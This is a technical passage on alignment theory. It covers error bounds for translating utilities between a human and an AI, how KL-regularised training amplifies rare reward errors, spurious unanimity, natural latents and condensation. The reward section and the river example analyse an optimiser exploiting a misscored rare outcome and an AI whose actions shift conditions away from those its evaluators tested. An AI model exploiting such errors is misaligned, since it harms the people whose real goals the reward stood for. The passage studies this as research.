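### Errors in the translation

A translation map can add its own errors. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1 and the map gives the wrong category with probability d. The translated utility is off only when the map is wrong, and then by at most 1, so expected utility is off by at most d. This bound holds only under the distribution for which d is the error rate.

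For example, translating "nitrate low" as "fish healthy" is wrong 10% of the time in the usual river, so the bound there is 0.10. After the dosing it is wrong 76% of the time, and the expected utility is off by 0.52.

Bounding an agent's regret requires two error rates. If the agent picks the policy that looks best according to the map, its regret is at most the map's error rate under that policy plus the map's error rate under the policy that is truly best. For the river, the sum is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86, well above the actual regret of 0.22. Someone who tests the map before the AI acts can measure only the second rate, 0.10.

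Putting utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 can also make ordinary differences smaller than the map's error. Suppose some catastrophe is a thousand times worse than the difference between healthy and dying fish. If the scale includes the catastrophe, that difference is only about 0.001. A map with a 1% error rate gives expected utilities to within 0.01, which is ten times the difference we wanted to measure. If we leave the catastrophe off the scale, the error bound no longer covers it.

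### Why rare errors can matter so much

An average over usual conditions gives little weight to rare states, but an optimiser may make those states common. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate this effect exactly for one standard form of training. Developers train a language model to maximise a reward, minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If training reaches the optimum for a reward u_A, the expected value of any other reward u_H changes by

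Cov(u_H, e^(u_A/λ) / E[e^(u_A/λ)]),

where the covariance and the mean are both taken under the original model. The second term is the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. This covariance is more useful than a plain correlation because it gives extra weight to the outputs that the optimiser will favour.

In the usual river, such training would help the human. With λ at about 0.72, the formula gives the human an expected utility of 0.74, the same value the averaged utilities gave. The formula doesn't describe the dosing, which also changes how often fish are healthy within each of the AI's categories.

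Rare errors can still make such training go badly. Suppose the human and the AI both assign a utility of 1 to half of the outcomes and 0 to the rest, with one exception. In one outcome in a million, a broken sensor gives an impossibly good reading. The AI gives this outcome a utility of 2, and the human gives it 0. The correlation distance between the two functions is only 0.002. The effect of training depends on the penalty:

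| Penalty λ | Probability of the broken-sensor outcome | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Training with the larger penalty helps the human a lot, but halving the penalty does severe harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a faulty one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

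Real training may not reach the optimum. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, three widely used training algorithms fell well short of it. Choosing the best of N sampled outputs came close, but it can select only outputs that the original model produces. The chance of the broken sensor appearing among them would be 0.1% with a thousand samples and 63% with a million.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that if training stops after a limited time, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect on the resulting policy. This is because the training method it analyses changes an output's score in proportion to the output's current probability. The probability below which the guarantee applies shrinks exponentially with training time, so an auditor can ignore a rare error only if later optimisation will be limited.

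Some errors even help, because training can stall if the original model often produces mediocre outputs, and a reward function that wrongly scores these as bad steers the model towards better ones. Shang and colleagues' proofs cover a simplified kind of model, but they used the theory to design measures of reward quality for real language models. These measures weight each ranking mistake by the harm it is likely to do. They usually predicted training results better than a plain count of mistakes, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

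### Agreement about options

We can avoid matching outcomes by comparing how the agents rank a shared list of options or policies. The human and the AI can both rank "dose the river" against "leave it alone", even if each predicts the consequences in its own terms. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement, is the share of pairs that two agents rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

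*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how different reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, rank the same tokens (words or parts of words). The models' scores differed greatly in scale and range, but this doesn't affect a comparison of rankings. The correlations between the rankings were all positive, though they varied considerably.

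However, two agents can rank options the same way for opposite reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) calls this *spurious unanimity*. Suppose the angler wants the river's fish to thrive and the warden wants them gone. The angler thinks the fish will be healthy with probability 0.7 if someone doses the river and 0.3 if nobody does. The warden thinks the reverse. Each gives dosing an expected utility of 0.7 and leaving the river alone 0.3, so both vote to dose. If they both learned what the dose does from a trial on a tank of fish, they would no longer agree.

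Mongin shows that under Savage's theory, two agents agree spuriously on infinitely many choices if they have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

Spurious unanimity doesn't require uncertainty. In one of Mongin's examples, everyone in a poor country knows that a proposed bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, and another feels the opposite way about each. Both groups think the effect they want outweighs the one they dislike, so everyone supports the bridge. More information wouldn't divide them, but adding an option such as a bridge with strict limits on trade would. Mongin accepts that a unanimous vote can make a decision politically legitimate, but he claims that an outside observer looking for reasons to prefer the bridge finds only conflicting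 ones.

One possible remedy is to count unanimity only when the agents agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. Mongin finds this unconvincing too, because people can reach the same probabilities from different private evidence. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) give an example in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. There are three states, r, s and t, with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One option pays 100 in r and t, and the other pays 100 in s. Ann learns that the state is r or s, and Bob learns that it is s or t. Each now gives s a probability of about 0.04, so both prefer the first option, with the same utilities and the same probability that it will pay. But intersecting their evidence, as we intersect categories in a common refinement, shows that the state is s, so the second option is better.

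Small differences in belief also make unanimity a poor basis for combining preferences. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) lets each person consider many probability distributions, some more plausible than others. Nakamura proves that if people's utilities are sufficiently diverse and no distribution is most plausible to everyone, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must give at least one person no weight. This is true even if people's most plausible distributions differ only slightly.

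### What each kind of agreement justifies

Someone deciding whether to let an AI act for a human could draw the following conclusions:

| Finding | What it justifies | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The utility functions differ only in zero and unit | Given the same beliefs, letting the AI choose any gamble over the shared outcomes | An outcome that the shared domain omits or merges with others |
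| The correlation distance is small | Expecting similar verdicts on outcomes that are common under the weights used | Actions that make rare outcomes common |
| The STARC distance is small | Letting the AI choose any policy in that environment, at a limited loss | A change in how the environment responds to actions |
| The translation map rarely errs | Trusting translated expected utilities under the distribution tested | Actions that change the distribution |
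| The agents rank the options alike | Letting the AI choose from that list for now | New information or a new option |

Conditional questions can make agreement about options more informative. Asking the angler and the warden whether they would still dose the river if the chemical killed fish would reveal that they want different things. But an AI that tracks only nitrate can't answer that question, because it has no concept of a fish.

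## Natural latents and guaranteed translation of a concept

We can sometimes show that an agent must have some variable that determines fish health, however it models the river. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that this holds under certain conditions. These conditions concern only what two agents predict and how their models explain it, so we don't have to propose and test a translation map.

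The theorem comes from a research programme based on Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will come to use the same compact summaries of the world's details, because those summaries carry the information needed for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, describes the summaries as relatively low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers stand in for many.

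Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the idea with the problem of predicting the velocity of one molecule in a box of gas a long time from now. Someone who knew the starting conditions almost perfectly and could simulate every collision would get the answer. Anyone else, even a superintelligence, could do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the gas's energy, so they would all need the concept of energy or something equivalent. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are looser cases of concepts that different predictors all need.

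It is only a hope because two models can make all the same predictions but have entirely different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasised.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose one inspector reports on the river from upstream and another from downstream. Call their reports X₁ and X₂. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probability to every possible pair of reports, but Alice explains the reports with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with a different one, Λ_B.

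A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

One report then gives us information about the other only through Λ. The unknown bias of a die is a mediator in this sense, because earlier rolls help us predict later ones only by giving us evidence about the bias.

Λ is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, since we can read the colour from any one patch.

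A *natural latent* is both redundant and a mediator. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency story and otherwise print unrelated local news. The agency story is a natural latent because each paper contains it, and once we know it, reading one paper gives us no more information about the other. The story's headline is redundant but isn't a mediator, because the papers also share the rest of the story. The full text of the first paper is a mediator but isn't redundant, because the second paper lacks the first paper's local news.

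Exact natural latents are closely related to the common coarsening. Each observable partitions the possible states by its value. A variable that both observables determine must be constant within each cell of the common coarsening of those partitions, so the cell's label is the most detailed redundant variable. This label is a natural latent if the observables are independent within each cell. A single improbable state can merge cells of the coarsening, and it can also eliminate an exact natural latent. For example, no exact natural latent exists if one newspaper might print the wrong agency story once in a million issues.

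Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure, in bits, how far each condition is from holding exactly. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The *redundancy error* for X₁ is the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know X₁. The *mediation error* is the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the average amount we learn about one observable from the other when we already know Λ. All of these errors are zero when the conditions hold exactly.

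### The two theorems

By the first theorem, a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Each value of Λ therefore fixes the value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

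The second theorem gives the condition under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. It assumes that the agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Λ_A and Λ_B both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain if and only if Λ_A is also redundant, and therefore natural.

If Λ_A is redundant, the first theorem applies directly, because Bob's latent is a mediator. For the converse, suppose that Λ_A is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could use the upstream report, X₁, as his latent. This is an odd but legitimate model, in which he takes X₁ as given and predicts the downstream report, X₂, from it. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. So Λ_A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Λ_A must be a function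 of X₂ too. Each report therefore determines Λ_A, which is what redundancy means.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* infers from this that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines all the others. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in the labels on their values.

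These properties suggest why different minds might converge on the same concepts. A system with little capacity for carrying information from one observable to another would do best to carry the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with faulty inputs would do best to track what several inputs agree on. But the theorems don't show that minds actually do this. Only measurements of brains and trained networks could show that.

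When the conditions hold only approximately, the first theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ but not Λ′. Learning X₂ would remove part of their uncertainty about Λ′ and leave the rest. The rest is at most H(Λ′ | X₂). If X₁ determined Λ′ exactly, the part X₂ removes would be at most the mediation error, which is the information X₂ provides about X₁ given Λ. Because X₁ may not fully determine Λ′, we add H(Λ′ | X₁) to this second bound.

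### Temperature and a biased coin

Temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any chunk of the gas that contains a great many molecules, so it is very nearly redundant across chunks. The molecules move chaotically, so the detailed states of two chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent given the temperature. If another agent makes the same predictions about the chunks as we do, and can explain why they are related, we could in principle recover the temperature from its variables.

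Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch usually has the same median.

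Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. Carol gave that range a probability of 6%, and within it the uncertainty is about one bit. If we allow an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, then by the theorem the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so the true uncertainty is at most 0.058 bits.

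This example illustrates the first theorem, but Carol's median is not a natural latent because it doesn't mediate: coins with very different biases can all favour heads. Wentworth and Lorell do count the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent when the rolls are split into two large batches. The approximation is loose for Carol's coin when measured in bits. One batch supplies about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second adds about half a bit, because twice as many flips halve the variance of the estimate. Longer batches don't make that half bit smaller.

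Under a bound that Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv published in 1970, the best guess at a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half the variable's remaining entropy in bits. For a yes-or-no variable, this is because a chance p of being wrong, where p is no more than 1/2, leaves at least 2p bits of entropy. If 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain, someone who knows the coin's bias will therefore guess Carol's median wrong at most 6% of the time. The actual error rate is much lower, at about 1.3%, for someone who guesses heads whenever the bias favours heads.

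### Preferences that survive translation

Suppose Alice's utility function is u(Λ_A) and Λ_A is a natural latent. Then Λ_A = g(Λ_B) for some function g, so we can rewrite her utility function in Bob's variables as u(g(Λ_B)) and compare it with Bob's own. If Bob's variables leave 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, the best choice of g gives the wrong value at most 6% of the time. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the translation changes Alice's expected utility by at most 0.06. The same method works when her utility depends on several natural latents, each over its own pair of observables, but the errors add up.

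The theorem makes the comparison possible, but agents who share a concept can still want opposite things, as the angler and the warden do.

In the river example, suppose that each inspector can tell whether the fish are healthy, and that their reports have nothing else in common. Fish health is then a natural latent. An AI that tracks only nitrate does not meet the theorem's conditions, because nitrate doesn't mediate between the reports. Even when we know that nitrate is low, we can still use the upstream report to predict what the downstream one will say about the fish. In the river's usual condition the mediation error is 0.47 bits, so the inequality allows up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty about fish health, which is the actual amount in this case. But if an AI matched the human's predictions and also explained why the inspectors agree, its variables would have to determine fish health,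 even if none of them was a concept of fish.

The guarantee works in one direction. If Alice's latents are natural, we can express her values in Bob's variables, but Bob's latents may contain much more than hers. If Alice is the human and Bob is the AI, the AI has the variables it needs to represent what the human wants. But the human may be unable to express, and therefore to check, what the AI wants unless the AI's preferences also depend only on natural latents.

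The theorem gives no guarantee for values that depend on other latents. Suppose Alice cares about one injured fish that only the upstream inspector can see. Bob might use the downstream report as his latent, and that report contains no information about the fish. The friend who vanished ten years ago, in *The Pointers Problem*, is a harder case. If no evidence of the friend's happiness will ever reach Alice or Bob, a model that omits the friend can make all the same predictions. The guarantee also doesn't cover the toggle switch. If the lamp is on 51% of the time in one position and 49% in the other, seeing the lamp only reduces uncertainty about the switch's position from 1 bit to 0.9997 bits.

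The 6%, like the error rate of a translation map, is an average under the probabilities that both agents accept. Nearly all of Carol's errors come from coins that are close to fair. If Bob could choose the coin, he could choose a perfectly fair one, whose bias would give no information about the median.

The theorem also applies to a single agent that changes its model. If the old model correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new one explains how those parts are related, the old model's natural latents carry over to the new one. This would resolve some ontological crises. The element in a pure sample of carbon may be a natural latent of this kind, because any two pieces of the sample reveal it, and nuclear physics has a variable that determines it. But the theorem doesn't settle the diamond maximiser's question about carbon-14.

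### Explaining everything and dividing the observables

Bob's latents have to explain the whole relationship between the observables, but a real model may leave some of it unexplained. The mediation error counts in full towards the possible uncertainty about Alice's latent. Under the theorem, an AI that leaves one bit of the relationship unexplained could therefore know nothing about a yes-or-no concept.

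The agents must also divide the observables in the same way. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed the research programme in 2023, give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of zero. If the observables are the particles' positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Nothing is redundant in that description, because the centre of mass reveals the side but the distance doesn't.

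Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant places. Agents may describe the state of any one place however they like, since this doesn't change the information that place provides. The critics still disagreed, answering that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass, and that a series of small local changes of description can add up to one that mixes distant variables.

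Inspectors at separate sites can easily agree on the division. Agreeing would be harder with an AI that received only the average of the two sites' readings and the difference between them.

### Nearly equal predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two real agents almost never do. It tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* calls this the tiny mixtures problem and describes it as the main remaining loophole.

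Suppose each of the two observables is a string of 1,000 random bits. Alice thinks the second string is almost certainly a copy of the first, but allows a small chance that the strings are unrelated. Bob thinks they are almost certainly unrelated, but allows a small chance that the second is a copy.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a copy | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Probability of unrelated strings | 0.001 | 0.999 |
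| Approximate natural latent | The first string | A constant |
| Information in the latent | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Largest error in the conditions | About 1 bit | About 1 bit |

Alice's latent mediates exactly, and the second string determines it except in the rare case where the strings are unrelated. That case adds an error of 1,000 bits one time in a thousand, or about one bit on average. Bob's constant latent is exactly redundant and fails to mediate only in the rare case where one string is a copy of the other, which also adds an average error of about one bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 10 bits. Bob's latent gives no information about the 1,000 bits in Alice's, although it would determine hers to within a dozen bits or so if the theorem extended smoothly to unequal predictions.

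A 10-bit difference is small compared with the 2,000 bits in the two strings, but it still means that Alice and Bob flatly disagree about whether the strings will match. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* argues that agents with different predictions can in principle settle their disagreement by experiment. Here, they could compare a few pairs of strings. Experiments work for events that recur under stable conditions, but they help less when an event happens only once or when an AI's own actions change the probabilities, as dosing the river did.

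### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The redundancy condition used so far requires each observable to determine the latent. Earlier versions of the theory required only that, given one observable, the other add no information about the latent. A latent that mediates is a *stochastic* natural latent if it meets this looser condition and a *deterministic* one if it meets the strict condition. In the approximate case, I(X₁; Λ | X₂) and I(X₂; Λ | X₁) must be small for the stochastic version, and H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) for the deterministic version.

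Suppose a bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose also that you can't learn anything more about your skin from the mirror once you know the temperature, or anything more about the temperature from your skin once you have seen the mirror. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. It isn't deterministic, because a foggy mirror is compatible with many temperatures. But a coarser variable, whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror, is deterministic. The example works only if the mirror and your skin change at roughly the same temperature.

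Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, since one can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. However, their guarantee is weaker, because Alice's latent is a function of both Bob's latent and independent noise. The argument also assumes that the two agents' latents are related only through the data. Wentworth and David Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of comparable quality exists too. This is true when the conditions hold exactly, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case.

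They announced their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof first replaced the latent with one sampled from a single observable, so that one of the redundancy conditions held exactly. It then improved this latent until reducing any error would increase another, and merged any values that gave the same predictions. They believed that the deterministic latent's error was at most nine times the stochastic one's.

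Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof to try to tighten the bound. After about 20 hours, they found a mistake in a lemma behind the sampling step. The lemma used only the first terms of a series, but the terms it dropped did not shrink as the argument required. With Lorell's help, they found cases where the step could multiply the error without limit, and nobody could repair the proof. The translation theorems in *Natural Latents* don't depend on it because they assume deterministic redundancy.

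Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true. Two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates exactly, and its only error is H(X₁ | X₂). The hard part was showing that whenever both of these latents have large errors, every stochastic latent has a fairly large error too. In numerical searches over small distributions, Gillen and Harwood never found a case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

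In August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for every pair of observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same constant for all pairs. In the original proof, C was 1,771. A researcher who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also establishes their version.

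Later proofs reduced C to 698 and then to 96. Another result shows that no constant below about 1.95 would work. Researchers have also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits and Bob's own latent mediates exactly. With C at 1,771, the deterministic latent's error could be 1.8 bits, more than the total uncertainty in a yes-or-no variable. With C at 96, the error is at most 0.096 bits, so Bob would misread the deterministic latent no more than 5% of the time. If the true constant is near 2, as the numerical searches suggest, he would misread it at most 0.1% of the time.

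The theorem can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one with only a bounded increase in redundancy error. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a noisy copy of it. Consider a stochastic latent that equals X₁ a random 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. It mediates slightly better than a constant does, and has only 1% of the redundancy error of a full copy of X₁. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well as this one has at least the full copy's redundancy error, which is 100 times as much. Making the blank more common raises this ratio without limit. Lorell's theorem still holds because it bounds the total error, so a constant latent can make up for slightly worse mediation by having no redundancy error.

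### Objections to the research programme

Chan, Lang and Jenner, and separately Soares, objected in 2023 that the programme's main results at the time concerned infinitely many variables. Soares argued that such a theorem does not apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. Chan and colleagues gave the example of a rotating gear. Its speed is useful information to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase this information long before it reached another galaxy. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would therefore discard the concepts it was supposed to explain. Wentworth agreed that finite cases were the right target and said they had proved harder than expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this objection, since it needs only two observables and gives its errors in bits.

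Chan and colleagues also object that information theory measures what a variable determines but not how hard that is to work out, and this objection still applies. For example, cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the output completely determines the input. Similarly, Bob's latents might determine Alice's through a function g that nobody could compute. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and said that he was working on how minds encode abstractions. The 2025 theorem proves that g exists but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

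Soares also thought that Wentworth's claims went further than his proofs. For example, one theorem showed that if a small summary of the observations exists, the probabilities take a convenient mathematical form. Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist, but the theorem assumed that they do. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. More generally, he defended his informal style by arguing that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right way to do so. Chan and colleagues answered that more precision would have led to true and useful results sooner. The failure of the August 2025 proof supports their view, although the proof that replaced it is fully precise.

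Chan and colleagues were also worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks. Other researchers have done most of the larger studies of whether networks converge on the same representations.

Soares doubted that the theory would ever give a workable account of human values. He expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a vast number of other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it paid attention to. The 2025 theorem is compatible with this, because it can guarantee that Bob's latents determine fish health even if Bob's model spreads that information over thousands of variables, none of which is about fish health alone. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains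 Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which deals with how a model organises many latents at once.

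## Condensation and matching whole systems of concepts

A natural latent captures everything that a set of observations has in common, but sometimes no single variable can do this. Suppose eight inspectors report on two rivers. Each river has two stretches, and two inspectors visit each stretch. Every report contains four facts. The season (wet or dry) is the same in all eight reports, the nitrate level is the same in the four reports on one river, and the health of the fish is the same in the two reports on one stretch. The fourth fact, whether the inspector saw a heron, is specific to each report. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that these facts are independent and that each has two equally likely values.

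The season is the only thing that every report reveals. The season isn't a mediator, because two reports on the same river also share a nitrate level. The eight reports therefore have no natural latent, although they contain many shared concepts.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, covers layered cases like this by scoring a whole set of latent variables at once. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat 2026) points out that different neural networks learn representations that correspond to some degree to each other and to human concepts. So far this is only an empirical observation, and the theory is meant to identify conditions that would explain it.

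### Latent variable models and the conditioned score

The theory starts from a list of *given variables* X₁, …, Xₙ, such as the eight reports, and their joint probabilities. A *latent variable model*, as Eisenstat defines it, has one latent Y_J for each nonempty set J of given variables. Y_J *contributes* to exactly the variables in J, and the latents that contribute to each given variable must together determine its value. Most latents are usually constant, so we can ignore them.

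We can picture the latents as notebooks at an information desk, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Information shared by two answers should go in one notebook with both labels, or the clerk will fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both questions. Information that bears on only one answer should stay out of the shared notebooks.

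The *conditioned score* measures this cost in bits. For a set A of given variables, it is

S(A) = Σ H(Y_J | every Y_K with K ⊋ J),

where the sum runs over every J that overlaps A. The latents Y_K are the more general ones "above" Y_J, which contribute to everything Y_J does and more. The clerk always fetches them along with Y_J, so Y_J needs to contain only what they leave out.

The score can't be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. Any excess comes from dependence among the latents that the layers above them don't explain, or from the clerk fetching information that can't be recovered from the answers.

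### Why compression does not single out concepts

The eight reports contain 15 bits in all: one for the season, two for nitrate, four for fish and eight for herons. There are several ways to organise them.

A *separate* model gives each report its own latent. A *single-vector* model puts everything into one latent that contributes to every report, much as some image generators turn a single random vector into a whole picture. An *autoregressive* model takes the reports in order and gives each one a latent containing only what is new in it. Later reports depend on earlier ones, so each latent contributes to its own report and to all the later ones. A *hierarchical* model has a latent for each fact. Their scores, in bits, are as follows:

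| Question | Entropy of the answer | Separate | Single vector | Autoregressive | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 4 | 4 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Last report | 4 | 4 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Last two reports (same stretch) | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| First and last reports (different rivers) | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| All eight reports | 15 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Three of the models store the full data in 15 bits, so compression gives no reason to choose between them. Only the hierarchical model has the lowest possible score on all 255 questions a visitor could ask.

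The same comparison works for less tidy data. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. An autoregressive model scores perfectly on the full set of points but very badly on most smaller sets, and a single-vector model does well only on the full set. A hierarchical model has latents for the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and their common shape. It comes much closer to the minimum on most questions, but doesn't reach it, because we can't locate the centre of a cluster exactly from a few of its points. The excess over the minimum is the uncertainty about the centres and the shape that remains after we have seen those points.

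### What two perfect condensations share

A condensation is *perfect* if S(A) = H(X_A) for every set A. Eisenstat proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Each given variable, on its own, determines every latent that contributes to it.
2. Once we know the latents above a given latent, it is independent of all the others except those below it.

These are redundancy and mediation again, now applied at every level of the hierarchy.

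A second theorem applies when Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. For any set J, Alice's latent for J together with everything above it determines Bob's latent for J together with everything above it, and vice versa. Eisenstat treats the latent and everything above it, taken together, as the concept.

The two reports on one stretch show why. Alice's bundle for the stretch contains the fish, the nitrate and the season, and either report alone determines all three. Bob's latents for each report determine that report, so each set of latents also determines Alice's bundle. The two sets overlap, and by the second condition they are independent given the overlap. As with mediators, a variable that both sets determine, such as Alice's bundle, must then be a function of the overlap, which is Bob's bundle for the stretch.

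The proof uses a different condition for each agent. Expressing Alice's concept in Bob's variables requires that each report reveal Alice's latents and that Bob's latents have the right independence. Bob's single-vector model would meet his condition, but the proof would then show only that Alice's concept is somewhere in the vector.

### What survives when the scores are not perfect

Suppose instead that eight inspectors all visit one site, and each independently misjudges the health of the fish 10% of the time. No perfect condensation exists, because the reports are related but we can't infer anything in one with certainty from another.

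A model with a latent variable for fish health needs 1.47 bits for a question about one report, which contains only 1 bit. For a question about all eight reports, the excess is 0.008 bits. Storing the reports separately gives no excess for one report but 3.3 bits for all eight.

Eisenstat's approximate theorem lets us recover Alice's concept from groups of given variables instead of single ones. We choose several groups that each nearly determine Alice's bundle, and collect Bob's latents that contribute to something in every group. Given these latents, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's bundle is at most the sum of the uncertainty that each group leaves about the bundle and the amount by which Bob's latents fail to be independent when we combine the groups.

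If each of the two groups is a single report, the bound on the uncertainty about fish health is 0.94 bits, even when Bob's latents have exactly the right independence. That bound is nearly useless, because a yes-or-no variable has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Splitting the eight reports into two groups of four lowers the bound to 0.16 bits, but larger groups also include more of Bob's latents. A latent that contributes to only one report in each group now counts, even though it has nothing to do with the other six. The tighter bound therefore applies to a wider set of Bob's concepts, and a single concept of Alice's may be spread across several of them.

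In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a set of conditions, called *almost perfect condensation*, under which the theorem gives useful bounds. The model must have a limited number of latents, the layers must be approximately independent in the required way, and any large enough sample of the variables a latent contributes to must nearly reveal it. A low conditioned score on every question guarantees the last two conditions. However, a model can meet both and still have a high conditioned score on small questions, as the example of the error-prone inspectors shows.

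How closely two such models match depends on whether their latents are also *well separated*, meaning that different latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables. According to Eisenstat, if both models are well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is, the other model's latents fall into groups that match the well-separated model's latents one to one. If neither is, each latent is still nearly a function of a few of the other model's latents. Eisenstat outlined these results without giving full proofs.

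Separation can be hard to achieve. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the whole tree and another a single branch. If the branch fills much of the picture, we may need to see it to work out the shape of the tree, so the two latents aren't well separated. A random walk shows the weaker kind of match. One agent might remember the walk's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the time at slightly different points. Both models satisfy the independence conditions exactly, because once we know where the walk was at some moment, its past and future are independent. But the agents remember different moments, so their variables don't match one to one, and Eisenstat expects only that a few of one agent's variables will nearly determine each of the other's.

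### Natural latents as a special case

A natural latent gives a condensation with two levels, in which the natural latent contributes to every observation and each observation also has its own latent. The excess in the score is the mediation error plus the remaining uncertainty about the natural latent. If two agents have exact natural latents for the same observations, nothing lies above either latent, so the two latents determine each other by the theorem about bundles.

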